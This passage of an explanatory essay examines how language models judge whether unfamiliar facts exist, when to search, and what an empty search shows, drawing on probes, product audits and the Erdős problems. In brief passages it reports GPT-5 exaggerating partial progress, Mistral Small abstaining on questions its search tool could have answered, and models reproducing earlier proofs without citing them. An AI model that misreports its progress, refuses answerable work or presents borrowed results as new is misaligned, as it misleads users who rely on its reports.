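where p(t) is the probability it gives to each possible next token t. If the small model was unsure and the large model's entropy was near zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was unsure too, they labelled it aleatoric-like. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's activity alone. They also compared only cases in which the small model was about equally unsure, so that its degree of doubt couldn't give the answer away.

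When the small model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. Without retraining, the probe reached 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings, and online questions and answers. These results exclude borderline cases. When the researchers included them, accuracy on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to about 75%.

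Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that requires no training. They showed the small model its own candidate answer, as if it came from another document, and then repeated the prompt. They expected a model to copy the answer when it lacked a fact and to ignore it when many continuations were possible. The method gave AUROCs of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but did no better than guessing for Pythia.

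A signal like this could help a model detect that a birthplace is worth looking up. But the large model is only a proxy for what is knowable, and the proxy fails in the cases at issue here because both models in each pair had the same training data. If a new Wikipedia article gives a villager's birth date that neither model has seen, both will be uncertain, and the date will get the same label as an open-ended sentence. The probe predicts what a better learner could get from the training record, which contains much less than the world's record.

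### Why existence needs outside evidence

These results fit a simple argument about two imaginary worlds that are identical up to a model's training cutoff. A month later, a band in the first world releases a song. In the second, the band never does, but a user makes up the same title. A user in each world asks the model the same question about the song. The model's internal activity depends on its training, the text in front of it and any random choices made while it generates, and all of these can be the same in both worlds. If they are, no probe of that activity could distinguish the real song from the invented one.

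The above-chance results are consistent with this because they are averages over many names, and real names differ from invented ones in style. A model can use style to make an informed guess, as a reader might doubt "Methods in Intelligent Human" because it is odd English. The surrounding text can be a much stronger cue, for example when a user pastes in a hospital letter that names an unfamiliar drug. But the letter is outside evidence, and the model has to judge whether to trust it.

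Unfamiliarity is sometimes a good cue in itself. Let c be the share of real things of a certain kind that the model would recognise, and assume that it never recognises an invented one. By Bayes' rule,

odds(real, given unfamiliar) = odds(real) × (1 − c)

The Beatles' catalogue is finite and thoroughly documented. If a model recognises 99% of their songs, an unfamiliar title cuts the odds that the song is real by a factor of 100, and the model can be fairly confident in rejecting "Turquoise Submarine". If it recognises only 5% of lower-league athletes, an unfamiliar name barely changes the odds. The model recognises no events from after its training cutoff, so unfamiliarity is no evidence that a reported one didn't happen. ChatGPT wrongly treated it as evidence when it denied the capture of Maduro.

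The formula also depends on the starting odds, which vary with who is asking. In Brzezinka's first study, half of the unfamiliar names were made up. Ordinary users probably ask mostly about real things, while someone testing a chatbot may ask mostly about fake ones. A signal that reflects only a name's familiarity doesn't include these odds. A model can reason about these factors, since it may know roughly how well its training covered a subject and when that training ended. Such reasoning can justify a confident guess, but it doesn't settle whether most obscure or recent things are real.

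PhantomBench needed an outside record, a large text collection, to decide which of its concepts didn't exist. It acknowledges that the collection stops in 2023 and that a concept missing from it may still exist. It also reports that commercial chatbots often abstained correctly after a web search found nothing, but an empty search doesn't prove that a concept doesn't exist either.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The probe results above come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. PhantomBench included Google's much larger Gemini 2.5, but that model is now well behind the frontier. Larger models may be better at reading the cues. In the first Bielik study, dispersion separated obscure from fabricated athletes better in the two larger models (0.82 and 0.81) than in the two smaller ones (0.70 and 0.74). But larger models don't reliably behave better. In PhantomBench,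 the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 invented more than the 8-billion-parameter one on most kinds of question, and Qwen3 improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse at 32 billion.

The argument from the two worlds applies to a model of any size, but it doesn't show how accurate the guesses can get. A fair test would pair real people, songs and places from after a frontier model's cutoff with invented ones in the same style, and check whether a probe can tell them apart. Ferrando and colleagues' 283 songs provided the real half of that test for small models, but there were no matching invented songs.

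## When should a model search instead of answering from memory?

A model often can't tell from its internal signals whether an unfamiliar thing is real, so it needs outside evidence. But a search takes time and computing power and may turn up something misleading, and asking a person interrupts them. Whether the evidence is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely the model is to be right from memory and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

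### Comparing the options

Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, and let p be the chance that the model's answer from memory is right. Searching has a cost c and leaves some chance e of a wrong answer, because the search may miss the right page or the model may misread it. Asking a person also has a cost and a remaining chance of error, with different values. Declining avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user without help, which we can treat as a fixed cost d. The expected costs are

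answering from memory: (1 − p)L

searching or asking: c + eL

declining: d

and the best choice is the cheapest one. The table works this out with made-up numbers, which serve only as an illustration. The model has a 70% chance of being right from memory (p = 0.7). A search costs 1 and leaves a 10% chance of error, asking costs 8 and leaves a 2% chance, and declining costs 15.

| Loss from an error (L) | Answer | Search | Ask | Decline | Cheapest |
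|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.04 | 15 | Answer |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 8.4 | 15 | Search |
| 100 | 30 | 11 | 10 | 15 | Ask |
| 1,000 | 300 | 101 | 28 | 15 | Decline |

A loss of 2 might be a wrong guess in a pub quiz, and a loss of 100 a wrong dose of medicine. With these numbers, searching becomes cheaper than answering once L passes 5, and asking becomes cheaper than searching once L passes 87.5. In general, a search beats memory when

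p < 1 − e − c/L

At L = 20 the threshold is 0.85, so the model should search if it is less than 85% likely to be right. Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above 1 − e, which is 0.9 here because the search is wrong 10% of the time. A model that is 95% likely to be right would therefore do worse, at any stakes, if it replaced its remembered answer with the search result. It could still gain from the search if it weighed the result against its memory.

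The remaining error e also varies between questions. It is tiny for the currency of Bulgaria, which appears on many official pages, and large for a village custom that nobody has written down.

### When the model's confidence misleads it

The rule depends on the true value of p, but a model has only its own estimate. The estimate is most misleading when a familiar fact has changed. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro in January 2026, but a model with a 2024 cutoff might still put p at 0.99 for its answer that Bulgaria uses the lev. The true value is now close to zero, but a model applying the rule with its own estimate would answer from memory however high the stakes.

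In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is outdated. They asked six open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, and used entropy to screen out uncertain answers. On average, 55% of the outdated answers passed the screen, and models were more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in a typical correct one. These outdated answers named people who had left the post before the model's training cutoff. A model is probably at least as confident about someone who still held the post at the cutoff.

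Existing methods based on uncertainty or on signs of correctness also performed close to chance at detecting which facts had changed since the cutoff, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. A probe that the researchers trained on examples of changed and unchanged facts reached 0.83 to 0.95. It may have picked up cues such as how often that kind of job changes hands. It can't have detected the changes themselves, because they happened after the model's training ended.

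In another test, Elbadry and colleagues gave two models identical questions about posts whose holder had changed between the models' cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They conclude that the probe's score reflects each model's own state of knowledge. That is plausible, but the relevant knowledge could be just whether the year in the question is after the model's cutoff.

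A model can give an outdated answer even if it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on questions about who holds various positions. The models often named a former holder even though the newer name was recoverable from their memory. When the researchers replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a prompt that contained a time cue, 72% to 85% of the outdated answers flipped. So a training cutoff later than the change doesn't guarantee a current answer.

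### Reasons to search despite high confidence

Since confidence fails in these cases, a model needs reasons to search that don't depend on it. Two of them are that the topic changes quickly and that a long time has passed since the cutoff. They work together. Let v be the chance that a fact that was true at the cutoff is still true now. If the model knows only the old fact, its chance of being right today is

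p(now) = p(at cutoff) × v

If half the facts in a field go out of date in a time h, then v after a time t is 2^(−t/h). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) puts this half-life at under six months for rapidly changing fields, which is better treated as a rough guide than a measurement. A model that was 95% likely to be right at its cutoff is only 24% likely to be right a year later if the half-life is six months, but 89% likely if it is ten years. At L = 20, where the threshold is 0.85, the model should search when the half-life is six months and answer from memory when it is ten years.

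A model needs the current date to calculate how stale its knowledge is, so it will misjudge this if it doubts the date it has been given.

A user's report that conflicts with the model's memory is another reason to search, even if the model doesn't believe the user. Suppose a model thinks there is a 5% chance that a fact has changed, and users are four times as likely to mention such a change if it has happened as if it hasn't. When a user mentions the change, the odds that it happened rise, by Bayes' rule, from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The user is still probably wrong, but the model's chance of being right has dropped from 95% to 83%, below the threshold of 85%. WIRED's question about the capture of Maduro gave ChatGPT a report of this kind, and ChatGPT answered from memory.

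### An audit of five products

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how well commercial products decide when to search. They used a language model to generate 400 multiple-choice questions, each with "not enough information" as an option. Half are about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training cutoffs of all the models as far as the researchers know. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. The other half are about general knowledge, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Each product answered each question once with its maker's search tool available and once without.

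The researchers summarise the results in two scores, both of which run from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware − unaware) / number of news questions

When a search tool is available, a response is *aware* if the product searched and answered correctly. It is *unaware* if the product didn't search and answered wrongly, abstained, or chose the right option for a reason that didn't match the real one. All other responses are *neutral*, including those where the product searched but failed to answer correctly, since the search engine may have caused the failure.

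The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the general questions:

KIS = (confident and correct − wasteful) / number of general questions

A response is *confident and correct* if the product gave the right answer for a matching reason without searching, and *wasteful* if the product searched or abstained. A language model judged whether the reasons matched.

| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on general questions | NAS | KIS |
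|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

The fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing because the researchers' code recorded a search every time, whether or not there had been one.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did very well partly because of how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. On news questions with such a cue, the two products had NAS values of 0.83 and 0.85. Without one, the values fell to 0.58 and 0.57. They still searched on about 80% of the news questions without a cue, so they were responding to more than time words. But many questions that need a search, such as "What currency does Bulgaria use?", contain no sign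 that the answer might have changed.

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although its search tool could have supplied it. It rarely abstained on general questions, so its abstentions on news seem to signal missing knowledge, yet they did not lead it to search. The Bielik models showed a similar mismatch between signal and behaviour.

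The comparison between products isn't entirely fair. The researchers meant to tell every model to use the search tool only for current information or obscure facts, but they later found that Mistral Small had received this instruction and GPT-5 mini had not. Grok's instructions contained a stray sentence about invoices. Claude 3.5 Haiku often abstained after a recorded search, and in 31 of those 79 cases its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that their set-up, which limited the length of the model's output, kept the search results from reaching the final answer, although the stated reasons resemble date confusion.

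A few questions also referred to "the article" without naming it, and at least one had the wrong date in its answer key. Others were easy to guess. Without a search tool, the products answered news questions correctly 69% to 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four answers at random. No human checked the questions as a set or the model that judged the reasons. Without that judge, the KIS of GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral Small rises to between 0.97 and 0.99, so most of the apparent shortfall came from the judge, not from needless searches.

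The audit also doesn't separate new details from familiar facts that have changed, and the model's confidence is most misleading when facts have changed. Its models are also old now, with the newest from 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024.

Products from 2026 still differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The researchers also gave OpenAI models each other's instructions about when to search. The older o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those for GPT-5.3-chat, which is still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Most of the difference between the two therefore came from the models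 rather than the instructions.

To test whether searching helped, Amani and colleagues repeated the prompts with search turned off. A language model rated the factual accuracy of the answers out of 5. Searching raised the average from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, with similar or slightly smaller gains for DeepSeek and Grok. It lowered Claude's average from 3.41 to 3.29, although the answers became more complete. Many of Claude's frequent searches may have been unnecessary, but Grok searched almost as often and its average rose.

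All four models scored higher on the prompts for which they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show whether searching would have improved the answers.

### What needless searching costs

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which were unanswerable. Some of these were about the future, some rested on a false premise, and others were too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

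Most of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which lost 33 percentage points. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

The financial cost is easier to see. Xie and colleagues measure it in *tokens per correctness*, the total cost of a set of responses divided by the number of correct ones. The cost of a response is

g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x the number it reads, and s the number of searches. A search therefore costs as much as generating 500 tokens, a ratio based on typical commercial prices. Search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its costs kept rising.

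A simple change to the instructions restored much of the lost caution. With six of the models, the researchers tried telling the model it could abstain, showing it examples, and having it first assess whether the question was answerable. These methods raised correct abstention by an average of 11.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

Needless tool use can also make a model worse at things it already does well. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for solving maths problems. They classed a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem at least half the time without tools. Across six commercial and other leading models, average accuracy with tools available fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the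 researchers seem to have sorted the problems by the same scores they used as the baseline, so a few lucky runs could make a problem look easy. The study tested maths tools, not web searches, but the results fit the decision rule, under which outside help does harm if it is less reliable than the model's own answer.

### Should the model decide, or always search?

One view is that a model knows enough about its own limits to decide when to search. A preliminary study in *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave difficult science questions to four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, and let each model either answer directly or search for missing knowledge. The models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right.

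The models could also sometimes identify what they lacked. Ye and colleagues counted the failures in which a model's description of the missing capability matched a stronger model's diagnosis. Fixing all of those failures would have raised accuracy by about 14 points on average.

This shows that the decision to search carries information about p, but not that the model's judgement is good enough to rely on. Even with a 30-point difference, the model could still have answered many questions wrongly without searching. The questions were also hard enough that a model can notice it is struggling, whereas it can recall that Bulgaria uses the lev without any difficulty.

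Zeng and colleagues found much weaker self-knowledge in their maths tests. The leading models called tools almost as often on easy problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). In Ye and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved over 90% of the time unaided, and often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. A model's ability to judge when it needs help apparently depends on the task and the tool.

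The opposite view is that the model should always consult an outside source. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) takes this approach with a small, 2-billion-parameter model. Larger "teacher" models write encyclopedia-style articles for a permanent store, and the small model consults the store for every factual question. Hovagimian decided against letting the small model choose when to consult it because the model answered 28% of 250 exam questions wrongly without refusing or hedging. The store raised the small model's accuracy on three sets of questions from 20–33% to 60–84%.

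Even Evolve retrieves from its store only for factual queries. The small model first sorts each query as factual, coding or conversational. It still has to judge the type of question, which is probably easier than judging whether it knows the answer.

Evolve also accounts for changing facts by having the teacher give every article an expiry time, which may be minutes for a market price or a year for a stable fact. The system refreshes an expired article the next time someone needs it. But the refresh relies on the teacher, and a teacher without access to live sources can't add a change it never learned about.

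The decision rule explains part of the disagreement. If a small model is right only 30% of the time from memory, then with the values used above it should search whenever L is greater than about 1.7, which is nearly always. The commercial products in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's audit got at least 98.5% of the general questions right without searching, so a search with a 10% chance of error would make their answers worse. Always searching therefore makes sense for a weak model with a good source, but much less for a strong model on well-known, stable facts.

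A strong model can combine the two approaches by searching automatically when a topic changes quickly, when the question concerns a time after its cutoff, or when the user contradicts its memory, and relying on its own judgement otherwise. This policy is weakest on familiar facts that almost never change. A country may keep the same currency for decades, so a model would reasonably class the question about Bulgaria's currency as stable. If the user doesn't mention the euro, neither the model's confidence nor the automatic rules would prompt a search.

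## How should a model look for precedent, and what does an empty search show?

When a search finds nothing, either the situation is unprecedented or the search missed the precedent. To judge which is more likely, a model needs a rough idea of how often unfamiliar situations have precedents and how often its search finds them.

### How often an unfamiliar situation has a precedent

Statisticians can estimate how much a record leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher has noted 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which goes back to Alan Turing, puts the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species at 50 in 1,000, or 5%. In general the estimate is

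n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and n₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, pick one of the 1,000 birds at random and cross it out. The chance that its species appears nowhere else in the notebook is exactly n₁/N, and the next bird she sees is in nearly the same position as the one she crossed out.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Under their assumptions, a model that has only learned to predict text has, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of

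err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The singletons matter because they indicate how many birthdays the training data lacks altogether. Later training can teach a model to abstain on these, so the bound doesn't apply to finished chatbots.

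The same reasoning can be used to compare the training record with the world's record. Suppose the number of different kinds of situation in a record grows as the square root of the record's size, n. A million cases then contain 1,000 kinds, and 100 million contain 10,000. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is the slope of that curve,

1 / (2√n)

which is 1 in 2,000 for the smaller record and 1 in 20,000 for the larger. If the smaller one is the training record and the larger one the world's record, nine out of ten cases that are new to the model have a precedent in the world's record.

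The 90% figure depends on made-up numbers. It falls to 60% if the number of kinds grows as n to the power 0.8. It falls to 68% if we keep square-root growth but the world's record is only 10 times the size of the training record.

The calculation also assumes that both records and the next case are random samples from the same unchanging source. Training data isn't a random sample of what people deal with, since it over-represents whatever they write about online. Change over time is a bigger problem, because a model couldn't have learned from text written before its cutoff that Bulgaria had adopted the euro. Recent events are therefore new to the model far more often than the formula predicts. Most of them have a precedent by the time a user asks, because the user usually learned of them from a report. But the doctors with the first H5N5 patient had a case that nobody had reported before.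 The starting estimate should depend on the kind of question, and it should be high for most everyday questions.

### How to search

Suppose that Waymo, before the San Francisco blackout, had asked a model what would happen to its cars if the traffic lights failed across a whole city. The model should begin by describing the case at several levels of generality, because the level determines which earlier cases count as precedent. A search for "driverless fleet in a citywide power cut" would probably have found little. A search for "traffic lights without power" would have found the rule that drivers treat a dark signal as a stop sign. A search for "many vehicles asking a small staff for help at once" would have led beyond traffic to call centres and emergency phone lines, which have dealt with sudden surges for decades.

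The model should then search using the terms that people who deal with each version of the problem use. A call-centre manager writes about queues and staffing levels, and has probably never written about robotaxis.

The best-documented searches concern the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and Thomas Bloom lists on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how mathematicians gave OpenAI's GPT-5 problems listed as open and told it to search for solutions. Problem 515, for example, is about an integral involving a class of functions called entire functions. GPT-5 found the answer in a paper on subharmonic functions, which proves a more general result and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so someone searching for the problem's terms would have had little chance of finding it.

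The model should then check that the earlier case matches the new one in the features that matter to the decision. The paper on subharmonic functions solved Problem 515 only if its definition allowed functions that go to minus infinity at certain points, and GPT-5 helped the mathematicians find the passages that settled this. A near match can also be useful if the model works out what the difference changes. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connected the two, which gave a partial solution.

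Finally, the model should look for similar cases that turned out differently. Someone who read only about small power cuts would conclude that asking for confirmation at dark signals works well. Comparing those cases with an overloaded phone line shows that the number of simultaneous requests matters.

### What an empty search shows

Let p be the chance, before searching, that a precedent exists. Let r be the *search recall*, the chance that a search finds a precedent when one exists. Take 1,000 situations with p = 0.9 and r = 0.8. A precedent exists for 900 of them, and the search finds it in 720 cases and misses it in 180. The other 100 have no precedent, so their searches are empty too. Of the 280 empty searches, 180 missed something, or 64%. In general, the chance that a precedent still exists after an empty search is

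p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p]

For k independent empty searches, (1 − r) becomes (1 − r)ᵏ. The table shows how the result depends on the starting estimate and the recall.

| p | r | After one empty search | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 86% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 17% | 4% | 1% |

In the first row, a precedent is still more likely than not even after a good search finds nothing. A poor search, as in the second row, hardly changes the estimate, no matter how many times the model repeats it.

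The later columns are too optimistic, because real searches are not independent. A model that searches three times usually uses the same search engine and similar words, so whatever hid the precedent the first time is likely to hide it again. Let u be the share of precedents that no search of this kind can reach. However many times the model searches, the chance that a precedent exists never falls below

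pu / (pu + 1 − p)

If half of the precedents the first search missed are out of reach, u is 0.1 and the chance levels off at 47%. If all of them are, the chance stays at 64%. A second search is most useful when it differs from the first in language, database or description.

Many precedents are out of reach because nobody wrote them down, such as the smell by which an electrician recognises a fault or a village's rule about who speaks first at a funeral. Others are in private records such as hospital notes and companies' incident logs. Some are public but hard to find. For example, the main work behind the solution of Problem 1043 is in a 1959 paper in German, and a later paper in English gives the solution only in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the published review of the later paper does not mention it. Problem 281 follows from a 1936 result and a theorem that is apparently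 not available online. Erdős seems not to have known the theorem when he posed the problem.

People can also forget precedents in their own work. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes First Proof, a test in which eleven mathematicians posed problems they had solved but not published. They first tried the problems on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. A partial proof of the problem Martin Hairer contributed soon turned up in an archived copy of his personal website.

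### When solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be old

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 did have to connect different vocabularies, and it translated the German proofs so that the mathematicians could check them. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, therefore undersells the searches by concluding that the model had simply scraped its answers off the internet.

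Weil mistakenly took "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built by Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems marked open in December 2025. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it rated as possibly correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because of an ambiguous definition. Of the remaining 13, Aletheia had found five in the literature. It had worked out another four itself, but people later found earlier solutions to those. The last four seemed to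 be new.

At one point, nine solutions seemed new. That number fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts read the solutions, and again after publication. Feng and colleagues attribute all of the losses to problems with the literature rather than to mathematical errors. So at least five of the nine, or 56%, did not hold up as new. That is close to the 64% in the table, but nine cases are too few to test the formula, and the values of p and r were made up.

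The precedents were in unlikely places. Problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised they were answering Erdős. A 2014 blog post contains most of the solution to Problem 659. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team, and someone on a forum had complained that the question was too easy. The team's longest step was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended question.

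Aletheia's construction for part of Problem 935 fits the definition of new to the model almost perfectly. The mathematician Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction in November 2025, in a comment on a different problem. The comment came after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could have learned of it only by searching, and the logs show that Aletheia never opened the page.

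In other cases the precedent may already have been in the training data. Aletheia's reasoning on Problem 1089 never cites the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly mentions the sequel. Feng and colleagues suspect "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from training without knowing its source. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a similar case. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong answers, it produced an elegant proof that turned out to be identical to one Noga Alon had posted nearly three years earlier. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation what it knew about the question, it found Alon's paper.

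This suggests that a model that has just solved a problem should search again, this time for the solution, because the answer and the method provide search terms that the question didn't. An easy solution is also some evidence that a precedent exists. Feng and colleagues think their problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and they find it plausible that people had solved even the remaining four and never bothered to publish.

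A computer-checked proof doesn't show whether a problem has a precedent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems and that another system, Aristotle, put the proofs into a form a computer can verify. One of those problems, Problem 397, was an old exam question.

Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others have since posted failed AI searches on the Erdős website, which *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. In January 2026 Tao described Problem 728 as solved more or less autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution known, although similar results with similar proofs existed. A forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems supposedly solved by AI, had looked for one and failed. That failure is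 stronger evidence than a casual user's would be, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution, and it reports only that none had been found by the date of writing.

The same pattern continued on a larger scale. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public log that Tao started, with data up to 30 June 2026. At least 57 were solutions in which humans played no significant part and for which nobody had found comparable earlier work. For at least 24 others, people found comparable work only afterwards. So people have since found precedents for about 30% of the solutions that had no known precedent when the AI produced them, and that share could rise if they find more.

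Even careful curation can miss an existing answer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to check whether each problem was still open. It removed a group theory problem after a review of an earlier version found that the answer was already in the literature.

An empty search is much stronger evidence when a problem is famous. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946 and offered $500 for. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes it as one of his favourite problems, and it had appeared a month earlier in a list of the top ten. Specialists would almost certainly have known about a published disproof, so the recall of their combined knowledge was close to 1. If recall is 0.99, a single empty search lowers the chance of a precedent from 90% to 8%.

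### Can AI systems judge whether an idea is new?

Some systems that generate research ideas use a language model to decide which ideas are new. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested seven models on this task. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and scored each from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) based on the reviewers' ratings. The models received each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average.

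The main measure was macro-F1. For each of the five scores, it combines how many of the ideas with that score a model identified and how often the model was right when it gave that score, then averages the results. The best model, GPT-5, got 17.2 out of 100. Given the number of ideas with each score in the test set, choosing scores at random would get about 18.5. The models' typical error was smaller than that of random guesses, but even the best were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have been off by 0.86. No model correctly identified any idea with a score of 1. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the test with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best got 17.1. These models also favoured the middle scores.

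Yet the models explained their judgments well. They covered most of the reviewers' arguments about what was old and what was new, and made few claims that the texts they had received didn't support. They could apparently identify the overlap with earlier work but couldn't use it to predict the reviewers' score. This may be partly because Schopf and Färber averaged ratings that covered significance as well as novelty.

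Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used an easier test with more extreme examples in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They chose highly rated ICLR papers whose originality reviewers had praised, and paired them either with poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed or with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in one go. They assumed the generated ideas were less novel. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed every time, even though the strongest judge had got 25 of them wrong.

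Six models judged which idea in each pair was more novel, and small changes to the instructions had large effects. When the researchers removed a sentence stating that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with generated ideas fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. These changes show instability even if some of the labels are wrong, because two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

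Giving the judges five abstracts of related work helped some of them and made little difference to others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict on a single idea into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly classed an idea as a broad combination of known components. With the abstracts, its verdict was that the idea appeared novel "relative to the provided related work". The judge had treated five abstracts as a complete record of existing work. A search that small can easily miss a match, so finding none should hardly have changed the verdict. A judge also made the opposite mistake, dismissing an original combination of two concepts after reading papers that described each concept separately.

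More searching didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the test with generated ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, with only five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Because the two judges were different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra searching, but it suggests that part of the difficulty is in weighing the results.

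These studies test whether an idea is original enough to impress reviewers at a top conference, which is more than most situations require. Someone with a broken pump needs only an earlier case that matches, and a model can present such a case for the user to check. The mathematicians who searched with GPT-5 could open each reference, and they found none that it had invented, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. When a model says that something is new, the user has nothing comparable to check. After an empty search, a model should therefore report where it looked, which terms it used and how the closest case it found differs. It should use the word "unprecedented" only if the search was good enough to support it.

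## When should a model ask a person?

A search can fail because nobody wrote the answer down. In an example from Tang, Fan and colleagues' *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a dispatcher asks an AI agent for the day's delivery routes and forgets to mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. This isn't in the company's records either, so the agent can learn it only from the dispatcher.

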